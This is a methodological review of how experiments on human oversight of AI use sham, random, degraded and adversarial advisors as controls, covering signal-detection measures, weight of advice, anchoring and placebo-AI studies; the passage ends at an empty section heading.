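# Sham and placebo AI advisors as controls in experiments on human oversight

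## Why agreeing with a good advisor does not show oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system's output and steps in when something is wrong with it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Many people also do it where no law applies, such as doctors who read scans alongside a program's diagnosis and programmers who review code that a language model wrote. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. One way they say a person can reduce harm is by identifying an inadequate output and deciding whether to override it.

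Researchers usually study whether people can oversee an AI system by giving them a task, showing them the system's answer and counting how many of their final answers are correct. But if the system is usually right, a person who accepts every answer without checking will usually be right too, so a high score does not show oversight. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test drugs, because some patients who take a pill improve whatever is in it, so they give some patients a pill with no active ingredient. Similarly, in some oversight experiments, the researcher replaces the AI system with a control advisor, whose quality the researcher fixes in advance, and looks at what people do with its advice.

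In this report, the overseer is the person who must decide whether to accept an AI system's answer (the "judge" in studies of advice and debate). The advisor is the system or person whose answer, advice or argument the overseer sees.

### One hundred questions

Suppose an advisor answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 75 right. Overseer A accepts every answer and scores 75. Overseer B accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. B therefore earns 67.5 points by accepting right answers. On a two-option question, rejecting the wrong answer means choosing the right one, so B earns another 7.5 points by rejecting wrong answers. B also scores 75. (The half points are averages over many runs.)

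A has done no oversight. B has rejected as many right answers as wrong ones, so the good and the harm cancel out. An overseer who accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones also scores 75, as does one who accepts two thirds of the right answers and rejects every wrong one. A score of 75 is therefore compatible with any level of error detection, from none to perfect. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind will not show which is correct.

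An experimenter can test for oversight by replacing the first advisor with one that is right 50 times, then with one that is right 25 times. The table adds overseer C, who ignores the advice and knows enough to get 75 right alone.

| Overseer | Advisor right 75 times | Advisor right 50 times | Advisor right 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accepts everything | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| B: accepts 90% of right and 70% of wrong answers | 75 | 60 | 45 |
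| C: ignores the advice | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The scores for A and B hold only if their habits stay the same. An overseer who gets feedback or sees a run of absurd answers will start rejecting more. So the researcher has to present the weaker advisor the same way as the original, and should record how often overseers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, instead of inferring both rates from the score.

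A participant who always accepts the advisor's answer scores exactly the advisor's own accuracy. This accuracy is the always-accept benchmark, the first comparison to make for any oversight result. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which an AI model chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. Models already choose correct answers most of the time. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer in over 90% of cases. OpenTrust would therefore beat any genuine protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong model, although it provides no oversight.

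A more accurate advisor can also raise the benchmark above the scores of people who check its advice. With an advisor that is right 90 times, A catches none of its errors and scores 90. B catches some but scores 84, and so now looks like the worse overseer.

The same quantity appears in job testing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) defines the "AI floor" of a test question as the success rate of the strongest strategy that takes almost no effort and none of the skill under test, such as submitting the AI's reply unchanged. A question with floor f keeps (1 − f)/(1 + f) of the information it would otherwise give about a person whose ability matches its difficulty. At a floor of 0.75 that is one seventh, so the examiner needs seven times as many questions for the same precision. Better advice raises the floor, so the examiner learns less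 from each question about the person who receives it. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that people who lack the skill fall back on copying, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this kind.

### Deference, error detection and own knowledge

An overseer's final answer can result from deference, error detection or the overseer's own knowledge. Deference is accepting advice because of its source, whatever its content. Error detection is rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice because of something the overseer noticed in the advice or found by checking it. Own knowledge is what the overseer would have answered correctly without advice.

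Agreement that comes from the overseer's own knowledge is the kind researchers most easily misinterpret. Overseer C never looks at the advice. Yet if C's mistakes are unrelated to the advisor's, C will agree with 75% of the advisor's right answers and only 25% of its wrong ones, which looks like skill at spotting the advisor's errors.

B's figures are ambiguous in the same way. B may read the advisor's reasoning and catch some of the faults. But someone who knows 20 of the 100 answers and, on the other 80, follows the advice seven times in eight without reading the reasoning would also accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Both versions of B would score 60 with an advisor that answers by coin flip, but their scores would differ with no advice. The person who knows 20 answers would still get 60 (20 known, plus half of the remaining 80 by guessing), while a B who knows nothing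 and relies wholly on checking the advisor's work would drop to 50.

Another way to measure what people know on their own is to ask for an answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the resulting disagreements into four outcomes. When the first answer was right and the advice is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. When the first answer was wrong and the advice is right, changing it is correct AI reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. This is a great improvement on a single score, but it leaves out cases where the person and the AI system make the same mistake, which are presumably the errors most likely to go unnoticed. Asking first may also change behaviour, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it.

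### Control advisors and oversight protocols

Control advisors come in four main kinds. A sham advisor, or placebo advisor, looks like a working AI system but gives no real help. A random advisor picks its answers by chance, so they carry no information about the truth. A degraded advisor has a known number or kind of errors added by the researcher. An adversarial advisor argues for a wrong answer as persuasively as it can.

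Much of the AI safety work relevant to this problem is called scalable oversight, which studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes most of the field's named experimental set-ups. Sandwiching tests oversight with non-experts on tasks where the model outperforms them but experts can check the result. Kenton and colleagues credit the proposal to Cotra in 2021 and its formal version to Bowman and colleagues in 2022. In debate, two advisors argue for opposing answers before the overseer. In consultancy, a single advisor argues for an answer assigned by the researcher, which is correct half the time. In open consultancy, the advisor argues for the answer it chooses.

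*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that, outside the laboratory, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a setting structured like consultancy. More precisely, it is open consultancy, since nobody has told the model which side to take. In consultancy, the always-accept benchmark is 50% by design, so a credulous overseer scores at chance. In open consultancy, the benchmark equals the model's own accuracy, and A and B become indistinguishable again. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses open consultancy as its main setting for human participants, sometimes with an added intervention, whereas earlier studies had mostly used consultancy as a baseline for debate.

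Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, following Kenton and colleagues, observe that a win for debate may show little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They propose measuring the agent score difference instead. The researcher runs each question twice, with the model arguing once for the true answer and once for the false one, and records the probability the judge gives to the model's answer each time. The agent score difference is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If a judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, the judge believes both completely, so the difference is zero. Researchers need an adversarial advisor to find this, because they can't see how the judge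 reacts to a false answer until an advisor argues for one.

### Discrimination and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating oversight as a signal-detection task. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to give one response over the other. To apply it to advice, we need only the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice that the overseer accepts.

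d' = z(acceptance when right) − z(acceptance when wrong)

c = −½ [z(acceptance when right) + z(acceptance when wrong)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, d', is zero when the overseer accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. Response bias, c, is negative for an overseer who tends to accept and positive for one who tends to reject. (Some studies count rejections instead of acceptances, Peh and colleagues among them. That leaves d' unchanged and flips the sign of c.)

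For overseer B, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.70) is 0.52, so d' is about 0.76 and c about −0.90. B has a limited ability to tell right advice from wrong and a strong inclination to accept. An overseer with the same d' and no bias would accept about 65% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, and would score about 65 whatever the advisor's quality. B's leniency therefore raises the score by ten points with the advisor that is right 75 times. It lowers the score by five points with the advisor that is right 50 times and by twenty with the one that is right 25 times.

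d' cannot be calculated directly for overseer A, because z is infinite for a rate of 100%. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds one half to each count and one to each total. This gives A acceptance rates of 75.5 out of 76 for right answers and 25.5 out of 26 for wrong ones, and so a d' of about 0.41, although A's true discrimination is zero. The false difference appears because the advisor gave three times as many right answers as wrong ones. Small positive values of d' are therefore suspect when overseers accept nearly everything.

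(For numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from first estimate to advice that a person covers.)

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built a model of advice-taking on these two quantities and fitted it to ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and rearrest. They assume that people keep their answer when the AI system agrees with it. With h for the person's own accuracy, a for the AI system's accuracy, R for the share of correct opposing advice that the person adopts and W for the share of wrong opposing advice that the person adopts:

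accuracy = h·a + h(1 − a)(1 − W) + (1 − h)a·R

The first term covers cases where both are right, the second those where the person rightly rejects the advice, and the third those where the person rightly accepts it. A person who always accepts the advice ends up with accuracy a, and one who never does ends up with h. If R and W rise by the same small amount, the person has only become more accepting. The gain is proportional to (1 − h)a and the loss to h(1 − a), so the change raises accuracy exactly when a is greater than h. Berger and colleagues find the same pattern in terms of c. A tendency to accept helps when the AI system is more accurate than the person, no bias is best when they are about equally accurate, and a tendency to accept can hurt when the person is more accurate. In their data on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was 87% accurate and people working alone were 51% accurate,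 close to chance. Those people could have improved a lot just by taking more advice, without getting any better at spotting errors.

People took fairly little of the advice. When it contradicted their own judgment, they adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was correct and resisted it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those averages give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which describes stubborn overseers, the opposite of B.

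But R and W cover only disagreements, about a third of all cases. Across all cases, the AI systems were right 77% of the time, and people initially disagreed with right advice in 21% of cases and with wrong advice in 13%. This means they ended up agreeing with roughly 82% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice, for a d' of about 0.8 and a c of about −0.5. These estimates are rough because they use rounded averages, and for four of the ten datasets the researchers had to infer adoption by comparing separate groups of people. The same people can look stubborn or compliant depending on which cases are counted, so c is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers all cases or only disagreements.

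Berger and colleagues also compared people who saw AI advice with a simple alternative, in which a person and an AI system answer independently and a second person, who also sees no AI advice, breaks any tie. This alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The tie-breakers sided with the AI system in 71% of the disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a d' of about 0.48. This is slightly above the 0.43 of the people who saw the advice. People's own knowledge alone can therefore produce all the apparent discrimination in these data. The comparison involves different people, so it proves nothing about any one overseer, but it is a good reason not to read d' as a measure of error detection until a control has removed the effect of the overseer's own knowledge.

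### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

Most experiments have no control advisor. At best they compare people working alone, the AI system working alone and people working with it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that reported all three. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, a standardised difference between groups), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination did worse than the AI system alone by 0.54 where the AI system was stronger, but better than people alone by 0.46 where people were stronger.

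The gain over people alone is almost no evidence of oversight, since overseer A would show it too whenever the advisor is better than A. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment on fake hotel reviews (a different one from the data above) in which people alone scored 55%, the AI system 73% and people with it 69%. Anyone who followed the AI system blindly on 78% of the reviews and answered unaided on the rest would also score about 69%. The people in the experiment may have checked carefully, but they could have reached the same score without checking at all.

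Even when people with an AI system outperform both the system and people alone, they may not be detecting its errors. In the same experiment's bird-classification task, people alone scored 81%, the AI system 73% and people with it 90%. Following the AI system on randomly chosen pictures could not have raised the score above 81%, so people must have chosen well when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. That may well be correct, but it does not require error detection. Suppose, for simplicity, that each picture has two possible labels and that the AI system is equally accurate on easy and hard pictures. Someone who knows 62 birds in 100 and guesses the rest scores 81 alone. If that person accepts the AI system's answer without question on the 38 unfamiliar birds, the score rises to almost exactly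 90. Knowing which birds are unfamiliar is a useful skill, but it does not protect the person from the AI system's errors on those 38.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds the person's own answer, recorded or estimated, to the analysis of such experiments. It takes the better of human and AI alone as the baseline and calculates the best score that an ideal decision-maker could reach by choosing between the two answers case by case. The shortfall from that ideal has two parts: reliance loss, from following the AI system too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI system in their experiment with questions from the American law school admission test. The new analysis showed that people did follow it more often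 than was ideal, but that this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it in the wrong cases. In the hotel-review data that Berger and colleagues also used, the AI system was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained only marginally from having a human opinion to choose from, so a vigilant participant had little chance to show it.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, reached a similar conclusion using information theory. They define a person's share in a decision as the fraction of the uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the system's output is known. Overseer A's share is zero. In two laboratory experiments, this share tracked both what participants did and how responsible they felt, and it shrank as the system's abilities increasingly exceeded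 theirs. However, it measures independence rather than quality, so an overseer who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have a share of one.

Most newer studies of generative AI lack even the AI-alone score. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract the results, with small checks by the authors, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in earlier work, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, under 9% of the total, because the other experiments did not measure the AI system by itself. For those experiments, a reader cannot work out the always-accept benchmark or tell whether anyone beat it by catching errors.

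## Random numbers offered as advice

Psychologists measured how people use advice long before AI systems gave any. Sniezek and Buckley introduced the standard experiment, called the judge-advisor system, in 1995. The judge, who has the overseer's role, first estimates a number without help, such as the year in which the Suez Canal opened. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate and either keeps or revises the first one. Treffenstädt (2017) points out in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that the advisor in many of these experiments is only a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier participants. Researchers can therefore create a control by replacing useful advice with random numbers and leaving the rest of the experiment unchanged.

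The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that the canal opened in 1820, sees the advice 1870 and settles on 1840. They moved 20 of the 50 years toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39.

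### What the weight of advice leaves out

The canal opened in 1869, so the move from 1820 to 1840 was an improvement. Someone who first guesses 1870, sees the advice 1920 and settles on 1890 also has a weight of 0.4, but their error has grown from one year to 21. The weight doesn't depend on whether the advice was right, so a high weight can come from good judgement or from credulity.

The formula also breaks down when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the first estimate is 100, the advice 102 and the final estimate 105, the weight is 2.5. Researchers drop such cases or truncate every weight to between 0 and 1, and their choices can change the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts with advice from a company's AI system, a personal AI system or a human expert.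 When forecasts with less than five units between the first estimate and the advice were dropped and the remaining weights truncated, the average weights were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44. Fitting a single weight for each source to all the forecasts gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which moved the company's system from lowest to highest. The confidence intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable.

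Truncation is a particular problem when the advice is random. Bailey and colleagues note that researchers typically set the weight to zero when someone moves away from the advice. Suppose people ignore the advice but their second guesses vary a little. Half of them move 10 units towards advice that is 50 units away, and the other half move 10 units away from it. The weights are +0.2 and −0.2, which average zero. After truncation the average is 0.1, although the advice had no influence. Bailey and colleagues don't think truncation matters much in general, because most final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice. It could matter more where people have good reason to ignore the advice.

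*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very near to or very far from their own estimate. When the advice was near, they often kept their number but became more confident in it, so advice can have an effect even when its measured weight is zero. Random numbers will usually be further from people's estimates than real advice is. A fair comparison therefore needs the same numbers under different descriptions, or at least numbers at similar distances from people's estimates.

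The experiment uses the first estimate to measure a participant's own knowledge, but that estimate may not stay independent of the advisor for long, because people can learn from advice over a series of questions. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) calls this learning a neglected advantage of taking advice.

### Yes-or-no questions

A person who has to answer yes or no cannot move 40% of the way toward the advice. According to Treffenstädt, the usual measure for such tasks is the share of final answers that match the advice. But this share includes agreement that comes from the person's own knowledge. Overseer C, who ignores the advice, would still match an equally accurate advisor on 62.5% of two-option questions.

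Many AI studies keep the three steps and look at who changes their answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. Participants made a prediction, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AI advisors, and then answered again. Each advisor was right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases, so always accepting a single advisor's answer would give 70% accuracy. The researchers chose tasks on which people alone scored 60–70%. When the advisors in a panel largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenting advisor reduced the pressure to conform. Since every advisor was informative, we cannot infer from these results how people would have treated a panel that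 answered at random.

Another solution is to have people answer a yes-or-no question on a scale. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) used a slider that ran from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other, and calculated the weight of advice from its position before and after the advice. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who starts at 10, sees advice at 80 and moves to 40 has a weight of about 0.43. That person still favors the first answer, so counting switches would miss the effect. The researchers capped the weights at 5 instead of 1 because people sometimes became more confident than the advisor.

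They also gave everyone the same advice, based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, and told half that it came from an AI system and half that it came from people. The label mainly affected how often participants moved the slider by more than a small threshold. Those who did change their answer used the advice in much the same way under both labels. On a task about dating paintings, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points with the AI label and by 7.1 with the human label. Because the advice was identical, only the label can explain the gap. Most participants thought that AI was better at this task, so the gap is fairly direct evidence of deference, which improved accuracy because the advice was more accurate than the participants. But the experiment cannot explain the 7.1 points that people gained under the less trusted label. To explain that gain, researchers need an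 advisor whose description gives people no reason to change their answers.

### Advice described as useless

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments with this kind of advice. Adults made numerical estimates, saw advice that the researchers had introduced as useless, and then made final estimates, which still moved systematically towards the advice.

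In one version, the researchers told participants that the advice came from a random number generator. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter reviewing such experiments, reports that this advice influenced participants about as much as advice from humans not presented as experts. For scale, Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.37 for neutrally described advisors, though across many different tasks.

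The participants had paid attention to the descriptions. When Schultze and colleagues ranked the advisors, people gave more weight to those with a high rank, although the advice was the same for all ranks. They gave less weight to wildly implausible numbers, but still some, even when the numbers supposedly came from the random number generator. Participants who had to think of reasons why the advice might be correct gave it more weight, and those who had to think of reasons why it might be wrong gave it less.

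Schultze and colleagues explain the movement by anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number merely because they have seen it. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The average estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. This 20-point difference is 0.36 of the 55-point difference between the anchors. That ratio is close to the average weight of real advice, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because nobody in the wheel experiment gave a first estimate.

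To separate anchoring from deliberate use, Schultze and colleagues controlled for how far people used the advice intentionally, and the shift towards useless advice remained. The part of the shift they attribute to anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice. If that holds generally, random numbers can serve as a baseline for real advice. For example, if people gave a weight of 0.45 to an AI system's advice and 0.30 to the same numbers from a random generator, the difference of 0.15 would be the effect of believing in the source, and the other 0.30 would not be deference to the AI system.

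An experiment that uses random advice as a baseline also needs a group that makes both estimates without seeing advice. A person whose first guess was extreme will often make a more moderate second guess without any help, and if the advice is near the middle of the plausible range, the second guess will be closer to it. The no-advice group would show how much of the movement comes from this drift.

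### Too little and too much

People's movement towards useless numbers is compatible with the most consistent finding in this field, which is that people give advice too little weight (egocentric discounting). The two findings seem contradictory only if we ignore how much weight the advice deserves.

If the person's and the advisor's errors are independent and neither tends to err in one direction, the most accurate combination weights each estimate by its precision:

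best weight = s² / (s² + a²)

Here s and a are the typical sizes of the person's and the advisor's errors, measured as standard deviations. The table sets s to 1 and compares the best weight with the average weight of 0.39. The last two columns give the average squared error of the final estimate, which would be 1 for a person who ignored the advice.

| Advisor's typical error | Best weight | Squared error at best weight | Squared error at weight 0.39 |
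|---|---|---|---|
| Half the person's | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| The same | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Twice the person's | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Three times the person's | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.74 |

A person who always moves 39% of the way towards the advice underuses the advisor in the first row, leaving about twice as much squared error as necessary. With the advisor in the last row, the same habit leaves more error than ignoring the advice would. As the advisor's error grows, the best weight approaches zero, so any consistent movement towards a random number is too much.

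People do adjust, but over a much narrower range than they should according to the table. Bailey and colleagues found weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisors whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. Correcting for studies that were probably never published lowers these to 0.29, 0.36 and 0.41. The descriptions may not have matched the advisors' real accuracy, which Bailey and colleagues could determine for only 35% of the results, so these figures alone do not prove that people gave the advice too little or too much weight. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* compares 46 people with a calculated optimum. They took account of how good an advisor was, but the advisor's influence was about 0.16 below the optimum on average, and it stayed under 0.5 even when the advisor was more accurate than they were.

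Most of the experiments that found egocentric discounting used advisors at least as good as the participants. Researchers who study only good advisors can observe people underusing advice but hardly ever overusing it. Similarly, if people behave the same way with a highly accurate AI system and a poor one, researchers may conclude from the first experiment that people should trust the system more and from the second that they should trust it less.

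Some psychologists also use anchoring to explain why people take too little advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists it among the possible causes, since people may stay too close to their own first estimate. But if both the first estimate and the advice are anchors, anchoring is compatible with almost any weight on the advice between 0 and 1, unless the theory also specifies how strongly each one influences the final answer. There is also evidence that people favour the first estimate because they believe it is theirs. Trouche and colleagues (2018) secretly swapped people's first estimates with the advice, and people then favoured the advice, which they took for their own. Treffenstädt likewise finds more support for two explanations other than anchoring, that people know the reasons for their own estimates but not the advisor's, and that they overrate their own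 ability.

### Deference, anchoring or hedging

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the distance people move towards an AI system's estimate as a continuous measure of trust. The experiments with random numbers are a strong objection to that reading, because people have no reason to defer to a random number generator that the researcher has called useless. Politeness is also unlikely to explain much of the shift towards random numbers. Harvey and Fischer suggested in 1997 that people take a token amount of advice so that the advisor will go on helping, but that motive does not apply to a random number generator.

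Reasonable hedging is harder to exclude. Participants may doubt that the advice is useless, and psychologists deceive participants often enough to justify the doubt. Suppose a participant sees a 20% chance that the advisor is as accurate as they are and an 80% chance that its error is three times theirs. By the formula above, the best weight for them to give the advice is about 0.12. Some movement towards supposedly random numbers is therefore sensible, and there is more reason for it when the number looks plausible than when it is absurd. In an earlier dissertation on the same question, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), Schultze (2010) concluded that part of the effect came from misjudged validity and the rest from the way people test an idea. When they consider whether the number could be right, they think of facts that fit it.

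Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, tried to separate the two by presenting the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. In four experiments, people gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but still moved towards them. The size of the shift was related to people's confidence for advice but not for anchors. Hütter and Fiedler take this to suggest that people did not consider the anchors informative, which counts against hedging. But I would expect a weaker relation for anchors anyway, because smaller shifts leave less variation for confidence to explain.

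Studies of AI advice often use "anchoring" much more broadly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI assistance for pathologists, measures anchoring by the weight of advice. It cites a study in which general practitioners gave AI estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54, and interprets this as moderate anchoring. But 0.54 is close to the best weight for an advisor slightly more accurate than the doctor, so the result is equally consistent with good judgement.

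Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that "anchoring bias" is usually the wrong label for following AI advice. His main example is a pair of experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples consistent with that figure. In the first experiment, they then reversed eight of the AI's predictions in the test, lowering its accuracy to 58%. In the second, its accuracy was around 60%, and workers without AI did better than workers with it on the cases the AI got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins replies that people who believe an advisor is 85% accurate have good reason to follow it, and that they could avoid any loss on its errors only by ignoring it completely. Workers with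 AI also did better than those without it on the cases the AI got right. In the published charts, whatever made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones. The interventions therefore seem to have changed how readily workers followed the AI (c, in signal-detection terms) and done little for their ability to tell its right predictions from its wrong ones (d').

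This argument depends on what the researchers told participants, so it does not apply to the random number generator. Those participants had been given a reason to ignore the number, so any shift toward it that hedging does not explain can be called anchoring. That label is much less certain when the advice comes from an AI system with a good reputation, because the same shift could reflect anchoring, deference or a sound estimate of the system's accuracy.

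Monetary stakes offer a partial test of whether people follow advice deliberately, because they should be able to give up a deliberate strategy when it costs them money. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), some of the 853 participants received AI advice whether they wanted it or not. Monetary stakes raised the share of correct answers only among those who received advice, and the paper attributes the gain to a greater willingness to override it. Participants therefore had some control over whether they followed the advice. The advice may still have anchored them, because moving away from an anchor takes effort and people may try harder when they are paid.

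## Sham assistants that give no help

In the random-number experiments, participants saw a number that could shift their answers even if they didn't trust it. A researcher can remove the number too by telling participants that an AI system is helping them when no system exists. Any change in what they expect, how hard the task feels or how well they do must then come from what they were told. Researchers in human-computer interaction call such a change a placebo effect of AI.

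### Word puzzles

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people 45 seconds to unscramble each of a series of English words. They told one group that an AI system would read their heart rate and emotions from the webcam picture and choose puzzles to suit their stress level. The webcam switched on and an animation imitated an analysis, but no program analyzed the picture. They told a second group that the difficulty would depend on their errors, and a third group that nothing would adapt. Everyone got the same 20 words in random order. All participants knew about the three versions and were told which one they had.

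The researchers excluded participants who had misunderstood the instructions or barely tried, which left 255 of 369. Before starting, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they would do better than the other groups. The error-based story raised these expectations, but the more elaborate webcam story had no significant effect. Participants' ratings of their own performance afterwards followed the same pattern. Both sham groups agreed more strongly than the control group that the puzzles had adapted to them.

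Neither sham group's actual performance differed significantly from the control group's. The control group solved 70.6% of the puzzles, the error-based group 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%. A standard workload questionnaire showed no effect either.

In a second experiment, with 100 participants of whom 75 were analysed, each person attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam system supposedly on and 40 with it off. This time the webcam story raised expectations. People expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the system and 21.1 without it, and afterwards they still rated their performance with it more highly. They had solved about 24 in both conditions (61.2% and 60.8%), so their forecast for the sham was almost exactly right and they had underestimated what they could do alone.

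Forecasting more correct answers was also sensible, because participants had been told that software would pick puzzles to suit them, and the experiment gave them little chance to find out otherwise.

The finding of no effect on accuracy is less precise than it looks. Kosch and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 2.8 percentage points, assuming the difference between a person's two scores would have a standard deviation of 10 points. The published test result implies a standard deviation of about 25. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about five points in accuracy to a gain of about six.

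Kosch and colleagues also found that participants who expected more from the sham tended to gain more with it (a correlation of 0.28), and they take this as partial support for an effect on performance. But participants made their second forecast after finishing the first set of puzzles. Someone who was getting tired could correctly predict a worse second half, which would produce the correlation even if the AI story affected no one's score.

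### Letters and reaction times

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) looked for an effect in a much faster task. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second before a scribble covered it, then pressed a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it had been. The 66 participants believed that an AI system measured their stress through electrodes on two fingers and adjusted the pace of the task. Each did 200 trials with the system supposedly active and 200 with it inactive. The pace actually varied at random throughout.

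About half of the participants read that the system was reliable and safe, and that its first users had performed better and felt less stress. The others read that it was unreliable and risky, and that its first users had performed worse and felt more stress.

Participants answered slightly faster with the sham active (604 milliseconds against 611) and were slightly more accurate (90.07% against 89.35%, or between one and two more correct answers per 200 letters). Practice sped them up more, by 23 milliseconds from the first half of the experiment to the second. Neither reported workload nor skin conductance, a measure of physical arousal, changed detectably.

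To explain the gain, Kloft and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence for one answer or the other builds up noisily over time, and a person responds once it reaches a threshold. They used the speed and accuracy of people's answers to estimate how quickly the evidence built up, how much of it a person required, and how long everything else took, such as seeing the letter and pressing the key. People who merely hurry lower their threshold, so they get faster but make more mistakes. With the sham active, evidence built up roughly 6% faster, the threshold was about 2% higher and the remaining time was about 4% shorter. If these estimates are right, people were concentrating harder or felt more confident, and were not just rushing.

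However, the evidence that performance improved is weak. The statistical models allow people to differ in their general speed but not in how they respond to the sham, so they treat over 22,000 key presses as evidence about a single common effect, although only 58 people had usable performance data. Kloft and colleagues also report that the average speed difference was 0.12 times its standard deviation across people. With 58 people, an ordinary paired comparison would give a t statistic of about 0.9, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The same calculation gives about 3 for the practice effect, well above the threshold.

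After the experiment, 10 of the 64 participants in the final sample said they had not believed in the system, and another 27 had been somewhat suspicious. Kloft and colleagues report that the effect did not depend on belief in the system. That would be strange for a placebo effect, but their model could hardly have detected such a dependence because it gives every participant the same proportional change.

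### Why negative descriptions did not remove the effect

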